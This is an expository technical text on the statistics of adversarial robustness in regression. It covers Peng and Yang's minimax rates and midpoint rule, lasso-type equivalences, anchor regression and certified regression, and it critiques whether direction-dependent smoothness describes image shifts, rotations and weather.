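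Suppose f(x) = √x on the interval from 0 to 1, and the input can shift by up to 0.02 in either direction. Using the true f unchanged gives a loss of 0.141, and the midpoint rule reduces this to 0.100.

An unmodified estimator f̃ has the same rate as the midpoint rule. If f̃ is never wrong by more than e on clean inputs, then

|f(x) − f̃(x + δ)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x + δ)| + |f(x + δ) − f̃(x + δ)|

≤ 2·L*(f) + e

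The second line holds because x and x + δ are both possible originals of x + δ, and f varies by at most 2·L*(f) across the possible originals. The plug-in estimator's bound is L*(f) + e, so the midpoint rule can improve the constant by up to a factor of two but does not change the rate.

How much the rule helps depends on f and Δ. If f(x) = x and the input can move by up to q in either direction, f already equals the midpoint away from the edges, so the rule does not reduce the loss. If the input can only increase, by up to q, the rule subtracts q/2 from every prediction and halves the loss.

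The rule can also add error if the assumed perturbations don't happen. In the √x example, when x′ = 0, it returns 0.071, the midpoint of 0 and √0.02. If the input wasn't perturbed, the correct value is 0, and returning f(x′) would have given no error.

### The simulations

Peng and Yang tested the plug-in estimator on functions of two inputs, with r running from 0 to 0.1.

| Case | Function | Permitted changes, either way |
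|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(x₁·x₂) | Both inputs by up to r |
| 2 | Distance from the centre of the square | Both inputs by up to r |
| 3 | √x₁ + 0.1·x₂ − 0.5 | x₁ by up to 4r, x₂ by up to r/4 |
| 4 | √x₁ + 0.1·x₂ − 0.5 | x₁ by up to r/4, x₂ by up to 4r |

Peng and Yang compared three methods over 100 simulated datasets in each setting. The baseline was local linear regression, which fits a straight-line function to the training examples near x and returns its value at x. The second method applied the midpoint rule to this baseline. The third added a ridge penalty, which shrinks the slopes of the local fits by penalising their squares. They included it because other researchers had found that ridge penalties approximate adversarial training and improve robustness in some models.

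In Case 2 with 200 examples, the adversarial risk was 0.0273 for the baseline, 0.0271 with the ridge penalty and 0.0221 with the midpoint rule. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.001. The midpoint rule reduced the risk by 19%. The effect of the ridge penalty was too small to distinguish from chance.

The paper gives these figures for r = 0.5, which is probably a misprint because r runs only to 0.1. Correcting it to r = 0.05 does not explain the figures either, because the ideal adversarial loss in Case 2 is r·√2, which would be 0.071, and all three reported risks are far below that. Measuring the loss at only 100 random points should lower the figures only a little. They would make sense if r were at most 0.016, or if the figures were squared losses, although the paper describes them simply as adversarial risks. The ranking of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the size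 of the risks.

In Case 2, the midpoint rule would gain nothing if f were known, because an estimator equal to f already has the ideal loss of r·√2. The gain must therefore come from how the rule interacts with errors in the fit. This probably happens at the corners of the square, where the fit is noisiest because it has few neighbouring examples. The midpoint rule halves the loss from perturbation there, because the original input can only have been further inside the square.

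The ridge penalty barely helped because it acts on the wrong slope. With a single input, the local fit at x returns

mean outcome of the neighbours − slope × (mean position of the neighbours − x)

If the neighbours lie evenly around x, the second term is zero, so the slope has no effect. If their mean position is 0.01 away from x, reducing the slope from 1 to 0.9 changes the estimate by only 0.001. An adversary exploits the difference between the estimates at x and x + δ. These come from separate fits, and making each fit flatter does little to bring the estimates closer together.

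### Piecewise polynomials

Peng and Yang's second paper, which lets the perturbation set differ from input to input, uses another estimator. This estimator divides the domain into equal cells and predicts every input in a cell with one polynomial, fitted to the training examples within a distance h of the cell's centre. If the examples near a centre are too few or too badly placed to determine the coefficients, a small correction to the least-squares equations keeps the fit stable.

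The cells are about h wide, and h is at least on the order of r, the furthest an input can move. A perturbed input can therefore reach only a few cells, so the adversary can choose among only a few polynomials. This rules out estimators that are accurate almost everywhere but wrong at many scattered points.

For average losses, Peng and Yang set h to the order of

max(r, n^(−1/(2β + d)))

where β is again the smoothness exponent and d the number of inputs. The second term is the usual bandwidth for clean data. With two inputs, β = 1, a million examples and all constants set to 1, it is 0.032. For r = 0.01, the estimator therefore uses a radius of 0.032, which contains about 3,100 examples. For r = 0.1, it widens the radius to 0.1 and uses about 31,000. Widening adds a bias of order r^β, but the perturbation already costs r^min(1, β), so the rate doesn't get worse.

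The two-line bound above shows that this adjustment is not needed for the rate under sup-norm loss, although Peng and Yang call it crucial. The estimator with the usual bandwidth is optimal on clean inputs, and perturbations add at most twice the ideal loss. The wider bandwidth may still help in practice, since averaging more examples reduces noise.

### Choosing the bandwidth from the data

This estimator requires β and r, which people rarely know. Peng and Yang's adaptive version chooses the bandwidth with Oleg Lepski's method, which picks the widest neighbourhood whose estimate agrees with those from all narrower ones, allowing for their noise.

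For example, suppose three neighbourhoods of increasing width give estimates of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.75, with noise of about 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The second agrees with the first. The third differs from the first by 0.25, which is more than noise can explain, so the widest neighbourhood is probably biased and the method chooses the middle one. The actual test compares whole polynomials. It allows a difference of

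C·√(log n / (n·h′^d))

from the fit with narrower bandwidth h′. The constant C only has to be large enough, so a user would still have to choose it.

Peng and Yang prove that, for every β and r up to any fixed limits, the risk of the adaptive estimator is at most of the order of

r^(q·min(1, β)) + ((log n)/n)^(qβ/(2β + d))

where q is the power to which the average loss raises the error. For the sup-norm loss, the same formula holds with q = 1, and it matches the minimax rate. For average losses, it exceeds the minimax rate by a logarithmic factor. With two inputs, β = 1 and a million examples, this raises the standard term for the mean absolute error from 0.032 to 0.061. Without perturbations, other adaptive methods avoid the factor for the mean squared error, and whether any method can do so under perturbation is an open question. These results are theoretical, and the paper does not test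 the estimators on data.

### When nobody knows the directions

An estimator can reach the optimal rate without knowing how far inputs will move, because by the two-line bound, accuracy on all clean inputs is enough for the sup-norm rate, whatever the perturbation set. Not knowing the set can increase the error by at most a factor of two.

No estimator can always recover this factor. Suppose we know that f(x) = x, and that an adversary can either only increase inputs or only decrease them, by up to q, but we don't know which. If x′ arrives, the original was between x′ − q and x′ in the first case, and between x′ and x′ + q in the second. Someone who knew which case applied could limit the error to q/2. A single prediction for both cases has to cover the whole range from x′ − q to x′ + q, so its error can reach q. More clean data would not help, because the adversary acts after training, so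 the training sample doesn't show which case applies.

Clean data do contain information about the directions in which f itself is smooth, but the adaptive estimator does not use it. It has one bandwidth for all directions, so a steep coordinate forces a narrow neighbourhood along the flat ones too. With smoothness exponents of ½ and 1, a single bandwidth gives an error of about n^(−1/6) on clean inputs, compared with n^(−1/5) for separate bandwidths. Peng and Yang also leave open whether adversarial training, the usual defence for neural networks, reaches the optimal rate.

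### Linear regression

For linear models, the limits on each input translate directly into a method of fitting. Suppose the prediction is b·x = b₁x₁ + … + b_dx_d, and the adversary can move input i by up to cᵢ either way. The error on a training example (x, y) is then

y − b·x − (b₁δ₁ + … + b_dδ_d)

The adversary can choose the sign of each δᵢ so that every term pushes the error further from zero. The largest absolute error is therefore

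|y − b·x| + c₁|b₁| + … + c_d|b_d|

The added terms are the same for every example, so minimising the mean worst-case error amounts to minimising the mean absolute error plus a separate penalty on each coefficient. The penalty is high for inputs that can move a lot and zero for inputs that can't move. Away from the edges of the domain, the total penalty equals the ideal adversarial loss of the fitted function, because a linear function's value at a point is already the midpoint of the values it can take under symmetric changes to the inputs.

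*Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) shows that this equivalence is exact for the mean absolute error and the largest error. With squared errors, it is no longer exact because the penalty is multiplied by each example's error. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) therefore describes the result as similar to the lasso, which adds a multiple of |b₁| + … + |b_d| to the mean squared error.

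An exact link to the lasso exists for a slightly different adversary. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) limits the total change to each input across the whole training set, so the adversary can change some examples a lot and others hardly at all. If the root-mean-square change to input i is at most cᵢ, the largest possible root-mean-square error is

√(mean of (y − b·x)²) + c₁|b₁| + … + c_d|b_d|

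The worst-case error can't exceed this expression, by the triangle inequality, and the adversary reaches it by changing every input in proportion to the example's existing error. When every input has the same limit, minimising the expression gives the same solutions as the lasso, apart from a change in the penalty weight. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) restates the theorem and notes that the limits must be "uncoupled", meaning that the change to one input does not restrict the change to another.

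The best weights depend on the form of the perturbation. Suppose two thermometers are always correct in training, so any weights b₁ and b₂ that add up to 1 fit perfectly. In use, the first can be wrong by up to 0.5° and the second by up to 0.1°. Equal weights have a worst-case error of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3°, and using only the second thermometer reduces it to 0.1°. A designer who assumed that the perturbations lay in a Euclidean ball of radius q would minimize q·√(b₁² + b₂²), which gives equal weights and therefore the 0.3° error.

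If the thermometers' errors are random and independent instead of chosen by an adversary, the penalty depends on the squared coefficients. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Anchor regression* that random errors with mean zero add the variance of each input's error times bᵢ² to the mean squared error, because the cross terms average to zero. This is a ridge penalty with a separate weight for each coefficient. With standard deviations of 0.5° and 0.1°, the best weights on the thermometers are about 0.04 and 0.96. The less accurate thermometer still gets a little weight because independent errors partly cancel.

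The two thermometers' errors can also be linked. If both drift by the same amount, up to c, the penalty is c·|b₁ + b₂|, which equals c for any weights that add up to 1. If they drift by equal amounts in opposite directions, the penalty is c·|b₁ − b₂|, which is zero when the weights are equal. In general, a perturbation of up to c along a direction u adds a penalty of c·|b·u|, which is zero if the linear model's coefficient vector b is at right angles to u.

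The penalty can be useful even if nobody expects an adversary. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) bounds the prediction error on unperturbed data when every input has the same limit c and c exceeds

3 × max over inputs j of |Σᵢ xᵢⱼ·ξᵢ| / Σᵢ |ξᵢ|

where i runs over the training examples and ξᵢ is the noise in the outcome. Doubling all the noise leaves this threshold unchanged, so a user can set c without knowing the noise level. But a limit chosen in this way need not match the perturbations that the model will meet in use.

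### Anchor regression

All the methods so far either take the perturbation directions as given or ignore them. Anchor regression finds them from training data collected under different conditions, such as different countries, laboratories or time periods. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the variable that records these conditions the anchor, A. It may influence the inputs, the outcome and hidden variables, but nothing in the model may influence it. The method needs A only during training.

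The error Y − b·X has one part that a linear function of A can predict and another part that it cannot. With all variables centred at zero, anchor regression chooses b to minimise

mean square of the unpredictable part + γ × mean square of the predictable part

If A records which laboratory an example came from, the predictable part is the mean error in each laboratory. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, which treats the two parts equally. A larger γ makes the mean errors more alike across laboratories. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches two-stage least squares, which economists use to estimate causal effects.

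The weight γ also has an exact meaning in terms of robustness. Suppose the anchor contributes w·A to the error, where w depends on b, and a future shift replaces A by some other δ. As long as δ is uncorrelated with the rest of the error, the mean squared error becomes

mean square of the unpredictable part + mean of (w·δ)²

If the shifts can be up to √γ times as large as those in training, the last term is at most γ times the mean of (w·A)², and the shift δ = √γ·A reaches this limit. The objective therefore equals the worst mean squared error over these shifts, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove for linear models.

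Suppose a farm's yield Y is the rainfall X₁ plus other influences, and a satellite reading X₂ is the yield plus an offset that differs between satellites. The rainfall, the other influences and the offset are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Minimising the objective gives rainfall a weight of γ/(1 + γ) and the satellite reading a weight of 1/(1 + γ). The table shows the mean squared error in three situations.

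| γ | Weights of X₁ and X₂ | As in training | Satellite offsets three times as large | Faulty rain gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 8.11 |
| No limit | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

With γ = 9, the error under normal conditions rises from 0.50 to 0.82, but the error with large satellite offsets falls from 2.50 to 0.90. The last column adds random errors with a standard deviation of 3 to the rainfall measurements. The training data had no such errors, and anchor regression makes the model more vulnerable to them by making it rely more on rainfall. Bühlmann (2018) states in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* that the guarantee covers only shifts in directions in which the anchor moved the training data.

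Bühlmann suggests several ways to choose γ. One is to decide in advance how large a shift to guard against. Another is to leave out some of the conditions, fit the model on the rest and pick the γ with the lowest worst-case error on the omitted conditions. If all the variables are normally distributed, γ also corresponds to a quantile, so choosing γ = 3.84, for instance, minimises the 95th percentile of the mean squared error across values of the anchor.

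Anchor regression's guarantee differs from one based on the adversarial sup-norm loss in two ways. It concerns the mean squared error over a whole population, so individual predictions can still be far off. It also compares predictions with the outcome after the shift. If the rainfall itself changes, so does the yield, and a good model should predict the new yield. Anchor regression therefore suits real changes in the world as well as measurement errors, provided that a linear model describes how they affect the outcome.

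### Certificates for individual predictions

A certificate guarantees that a single prediction will change by no more than a chosen tolerance when its input moves within a given distance. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, compute such distances for models that average their predictions over many noisy copies of the input. Their certificates cover a Euclidean ball, so the limit is the same in every direction. In the proof, the worst perturbation follows the gradient, the direction in which the averaged prediction changes fastest, but the certified distance depends on the gradient's length, not its direction.

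Using the gradient still makes the certificates much stronger. On a task in which a network estimates the angle of a rotated digit, it raised the mean certified distance for a tolerance of 10° from 0.090 to 0.210, compared with 0.120 for an earlier method. In the normalised units of the experiment, a distance of 0.21 allows a change of 0.21 to one pixel, or of 0.0075 to each of the 784 pixels. The certificates don't cover further rotation of the image, since even a small rotation changes many pixels by more than this.

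The guarantee is also statistical, because Zhang and Frank estimate the gradient and the variance from random samples, using an approximation that is exact only for infinitely large samples. In a test on 100 digits, they found perturbations that broke the certificate for two of them. For most of the others, the smallest damaging perturbation they could find was two to five times as large as the certified distance, so an input can usually move farther than that distance safely.

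## Does direction-dependent smoothness describe real shifts, rotations and weather?

Peng and Yang use shifts, rotations and weather to motivate the anisotropic class, but they do not show that these examples belong to it. Showing this would require that every image move in the same directions, that the perturbation shrink as the sample grows, that the sample be large relative to the number of input variables, and that the inputs fill the cube. None of these assumptions holds if the inputs are pixel values. Calculations below without a named source apply the definitions to simple pictures and are not published results.

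### A shift moves each image in a different direction

A black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 pixels can be written as a list of 1,024 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If one pixel is white and the rest are black, a shift of one pixel to the right turns the white pixel black and its neighbour white. The vector δ for this change has −1 at the old position, 1 at the new one and 0 everywhere else, so its Euclidean length is √2. A shift of ten pixels also changes two values by 1, so its δ has the same length. If the white pixel starts in another part of the picture, a one-pixel shift changes two other coordinates, so the δ for that shift is at right angles to the first.

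A perturbation set Δ that is the same for all pictures must contain the vectors for every starting position, so its width along every pixel is as large as the cube allows. In the theorem, a one-pixel shift therefore counts as a full-size change along every coordinate, and there is no smoother direction to exploit.

The class also can't express invariance to shifts. The total brightness of the picture, which has exponent 1 and constant 1 for every pixel, doesn't change when the white pixel moves within the frame. But the class with these exponents and constants also contains the brightness of the first pixel alone, which can drop from 1 to 0 after a one-pixel shift.

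Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk (2011), in *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds*, made a similar point with a black disk on a white background. As the disk shifts, the Euclidean distance between the original and shifted pictures grows until the two disks no longer overlap, then stays constant. For images with sharp edges, the distance grows roughly as the square root of the shift. For a disk with a radius of 50 pixels, it is about 14 for a shift of one pixel, 28 for four pixels and 125 for any shift of 100 pixels or more. A function with exponent 1 in pixel distance may therefore have only exponent ½ in the size of the shift.

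### Rotations and snowstorms do not shrink

Peng and Yang compare the isotropic and anisotropic classes by letting the perturbation width q go to zero as the sample grows. The advantage of a smooth direction then increases without limit, because q^β₁ becomes negligible compared with q^β̄. But the size of a real disturbance doesn't depend on the number of training images.

Suppose one coordinate measured snow, from 0 for none to 1 for the heaviest storm. A perturbation set that covers all weather has width 1 along this coordinate. Since 1^β equals 1 for every exponent β, f can change by at most the constant L, whatever the exponent. For rotation, let 1 stand for a full turn. Rotations of up to 30° either way have a width of 1/6, which gives 0.17 with exponent 1 and 0.41 with exponent ½. Changing the exponent changes the result by a factor of 2.4, much less than the factor of a hundred or more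 by which the constants can differ.

The exponents matter even less for digital images. An exponent describes how a function behaves over arbitrarily small steps, but a pixel with 256 brightness levels cannot change by less than 1/255. For all steps h of at least that size, √h is at most 16h, so any function with exponent ½ and constant 1 along a pixel also has exponent 1 and constant 16.

The motivating examples therefore require a small constant, which the minimax rate omits but the ideal adversarial loss includes. If the heaviest snow changes f by at most 0.02, the ideal loss from snow is at most 0.01, regardless of the exponent.

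### Too many pixels and too few kinds of picture

The standard term of the rate, which is the error without perturbations, depends on the number of inputs, d. The table gives its value with all exponents and constants set to 1.

| Number of inputs | Standard term with a million examples | Examples needed to reduce it to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 0.90 | 2 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
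| 1,024 | 0.99 | 2 × 10¹⁰²⁹ |

A value of 0.99 is uninformative for a classifier, because an estimator that always gives a probability of ½ has an error of at most ½. Changing the exponents cannot help, since the class allows none above 1 and lower ones make the term larger. The rate applies as n grows with d fixed, and no image collection is nearly large enough for it to be informative.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs have a density on the whole cube, with a positive lower limit and a finite upper limit. Peng and Yang explain that this puts enough training examples around every point. A picture drawn uniformly from the cube looks like television static. If we divide the 1,024 pixels into 512 pairs of neighbours, the pictures in which the two pixels in every pair differ by at most 0.1, such as a photograph of clear sky, take up about 10⁻³⁶⁹ of the cube's volume. With any reasonable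 upper limit on the density, such pictures would essentially never occur, and the lower limit would make static common.

This assumption guarantees that there are training examples near every perturbed input. But if all the signs in the training data are upright and dry, there may be no examples near a tilted or snow-covered sign. The theorem therefore doesn't cover one of the most likely causes of error in practice.

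### Perturbation sets that differ between images

Peng and Yang's second paper lets each input have its own set of replacements, so its upper bound covers shifts and rotations. However, the bound depends on r, the greatest Euclidean distance that any input can move. Shifting a chessboard pattern cyclically by one pixel changes all 1,024 values by 1, which is a distance of 32, the length of the cube's diagonal. The bound is then the same as if the adversary could replace any picture with any other. The matching lower bound doesn't help either, because it requires a straight direction common to all inputs and applies only to isotropic classes.

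Peng and Yang's general theorem is more useful here. They state it for a common Δ, but their argument also works if each input x has its own set A(x) that includes x. The possible originals of an observed input x′ are then all the inputs x whose sets contain x′. The midpoint rule can use those originals, and the rest of the proof is unchanged, so the same two bounds on the minimax risk hold.

When shifts and rotations leave f unchanged, the ideal loss is zero, and the only difficulty is estimating f accurately on every permitted version of every image. The theorem can't give a useful rate for this, because such a rate requires a function class that describes images well, and the theorem's class doesn't.

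### Coordinates that follow the change

A change of coordinates can turn a rotation into a movement in a fixed direction. In polar coordinates, rotating the plane adds the same amount to every point's angle and leaves the radius unchanged.

For example, let f = r² + 0.1·x₁ on the disc of radius 1, where r is the distance from the centre, and allow rotations of up to 30° either way. The possible originals of a point lie on a 60° arc, along which f varies by at most 0.1, so the ideal loss is 0.05. In the original coordinates, points in different places move in different directions, so a common Δ has to include steps of up to 0.52 in every direction. With this Δ, the ideal loss is 0.55, eleven times as large.

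Images need another step, because rotating a picture changes many pixel values at once. Suppose we read the brightness around a circle in the picture and write it as a sum of waves, where wave k has k peaks and equals

h_k·cos(kθ − α_k)

Rotating the picture by φ adds k·φ to α_k and leaves the height h_k unchanged. The difference α_k − k·α₁ therefore stays the same too. If we describe the circle by α₁, these differences and the heights, a rotation by φ adds φ to α₁ for every picture and changes nothing else. Cyclic shifts along a row of pixels work the same way. For the single white pixel, a shift of ten pixels now changes α₁ ten times as much as a shift of one.

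These coordinates fail when the first wave is weak, because a little noise can then change α₁ a lot and change the difference for wave k about k times as much. A regular octagon, the outline of a stop sign, has no first wave around its centre, so α₁ is undefined.

Nagaraj and colleagues instead use optical flow, which records how far each point has to move to turn one picture into another. They tested it on patches cut from random positions in a single photograph. A standard method recovered the arrangement of those positions almost perfectly from the flow distances. But optical flow usually relies on each point keeping its brightness as it moves, a condition that falling snow violates.

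For weather, the nuisance setting of a learned generator G could serve as the coordinate. Each picture would then consist of its content and a setting, and a change of weather would change only the setting. One difficulty is that the generator's scale is arbitrary. If f changes steadily with a snow setting s, its exponent is 1, but relabeling the settings as u = s² makes the exponent ½. The total change in f between clear weather and the worst storm is the same on both scales, so here too the constant is more meaningful than the exponent.

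Second, snow can cover a sign so completely that two different signs produce the same picture. Content and setting can't then be recovered from the picture, so they are not coordinates of it. The ideal loss is at least half the difference between the two signs' values of f, even if f barely changes with the snow setting for each sign.

Even when the right coordinate is known, a trained network may not be smooth along it. The networks that Engstrom and colleagues tested failed at scattered angles, even though a small rotation hardly changes the true label.

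### What geometric stability adds

A function can be nearly unchanged by small movements without being exactly invariant. In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, Bietti, Venturi and Bruna study functions formed by averaging another function g over a set of transformations:

f(x) = Σ h(σ)·g(σx)

Here σ runs over the set, which need not be a group, and the weights h(σ) add up to 1. Suppose g lies between 0 and 1 and the set contains the five horizontal shifts of up to two pixels either way, with equal weights. When the picture moves horizontally by one pixel, four of the five terms in the average remain and one is replaced, so f changes by at most 0.2. This limit applies to every picture, although the corresponding vector δ differs between pictures.

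Their estimator is kernel ridge regression with a kernel that averages similarities over the same set of transformations. With 100 equally weighted transformations that do not form a group, the proven gain in sample size is 100^(1/α), where α is above 1 and increases with the smoothness of the kernel. With α = 2, the gain is 10, compared with the 100 possible for a group. They attribute the difference to their method of proof, which is less precise when the set is not a group, so the true gain could be larger.

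The paper also covers a rough model of deformations, in which pixels can change their relative positions slightly. A row of 20 pixels has 20 cyclic shifts but at least 48,000 of these deformations, so the possible gain is much larger. However, each deformation only reorders the pixels, which the paper describes as closer to local shuffling than to real distortion.

Even large gains of this kind barely reduce the error bound when images have many pixels. For an invariant function with exponent 1, the bound on the mean squared error is of order n^(−2/(d + 1)). With d = 1,024 pixels and n = 1 million examples, this term is 0.97. The full gain from invariance to all cyclic shifts of a 1,024-pixel row is equivalent to multiplying the sample size by 1,024, which reduces the term only to 0.96. The results also cover only average error on clean inputs, so they do not guarantee accuracy under the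 worst shift.

There is better evidence that trained networks become less sensitive in some directions than in others. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) divided a network's sensitivity to random smooth distortions by its sensitivity to generic changes. This ratio was about 1 before training and fell by several powers of ten in the best designs. Across 15 designs trained on CIFAR-10, test error was roughly 0.2 times the square root of the ratio, so a ratio of 0.01 went with an error of about 2%. Sensitivity to distortions alone was not strongly related to test error.

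This finding supports the general idea behind anisotropic smoothness but not the version with fixed axes, because a smooth distortion changes different pixels in each image. It is a correlation, and it concerns only typical distortions, so a network can have a low ratio and still fail at the worst angle.

### Images near a low-dimensional set

Several estimators avoid the problem of too many input variables if the data occupy a set of much lower dimension. *Local polynomial regression on unknown manifolds* (Bickel and Li, 2007) proves that ordinary local polynomial regression achieves the best rate for the lower dimension when the inputs lie on or near a smooth surface, even when the surface is unknown. *Minimax Optimal Regression over Sobolev Spaces via Laplacian Regularization on Neighborhood Graphs* (2021) proves a similar result for a method that penalises differences between neighbouring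 training inputs. Its rate for the mean squared error is n^(−2/(2 + m)), where m is the dimension of the surface and must be below 4. With a million examples, the rate is 0.004 for m = 3, compared with 0.97 if m were replaced by 1,024.

*k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) shows that the average of the k nearest neighbours adapts in the same way, and that only the dimension near the new input matters. It measures dimension by how quickly the share of inputs inside a ball grows with the radius. In m dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the share by about 2^m.

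The white pixel shows why the choice of distance still matters. There are 1,024 pictures with one white pixel, and any two are √2 apart. A ball of radius 1 around one of them contains only that picture, while a ball of radius 2 contains all 1,024. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by 2¹⁰, so the pictures seem to form a ten-dimensional set at this scale, although two numbers specify the pixel's position. The nearest-neighbour theory allows other distances, and the distance between positions would give a dimension of about 2.

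Hammond (2026), in *Geometric Stability and Sample Complexity for Compositional Function Priors*, comes closer to describing harmless directions that vary between inputs. The inputs lie in a thin tube around a curved k-dimensional surface, and the true function depends only on the nearest point of the surface. Moving an input straight away from the surface leaves the function unchanged, and this direction turns as the surface curves. The model has the form

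f(x) = g(Ax + Δh(x))

where A takes k weighted sums of the inputs, Δh is a correction and g is a smooth function of the result. (The Δ here is part of the correction's name and has nothing to do with the perturbation set.) Hammond proves that the necessary correction is at most proportional to the curvature, and that the part of the model's complexity that depends most heavily on the full number of inputs shrinks with the correction. In an example with a parabola in the plane, no function of a single weighted sum of the inputs can match the target throughout the tube. A fixed set of axes is therefore not enough in general.

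The theorem requires the surface to have more than d/2 derivatives, which means more than 512 for a picture of 1,024 pixels. According to Nagaraj and colleagues, the set of pictures produced by moving an object with sharp edges is not differentiable even once. Camera blur softens the edges, but the theorem also requires the higher derivatives to be small. Hammond neither claims that the rate is optimal nor studies perturbed inputs.

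None of these results guarantees accuracy on images away from the training data. Whether a perturbation creates such an image depends on the training set. Training on random shifts and rotations removed more than half of the CIFAR-10 errors that Engstrom and colleagues found by grid search. This training did not change how the true labels depend on the angle, so most of the standard network's errors must have come from poor estimates at the moved images, not from unavoidable loss.
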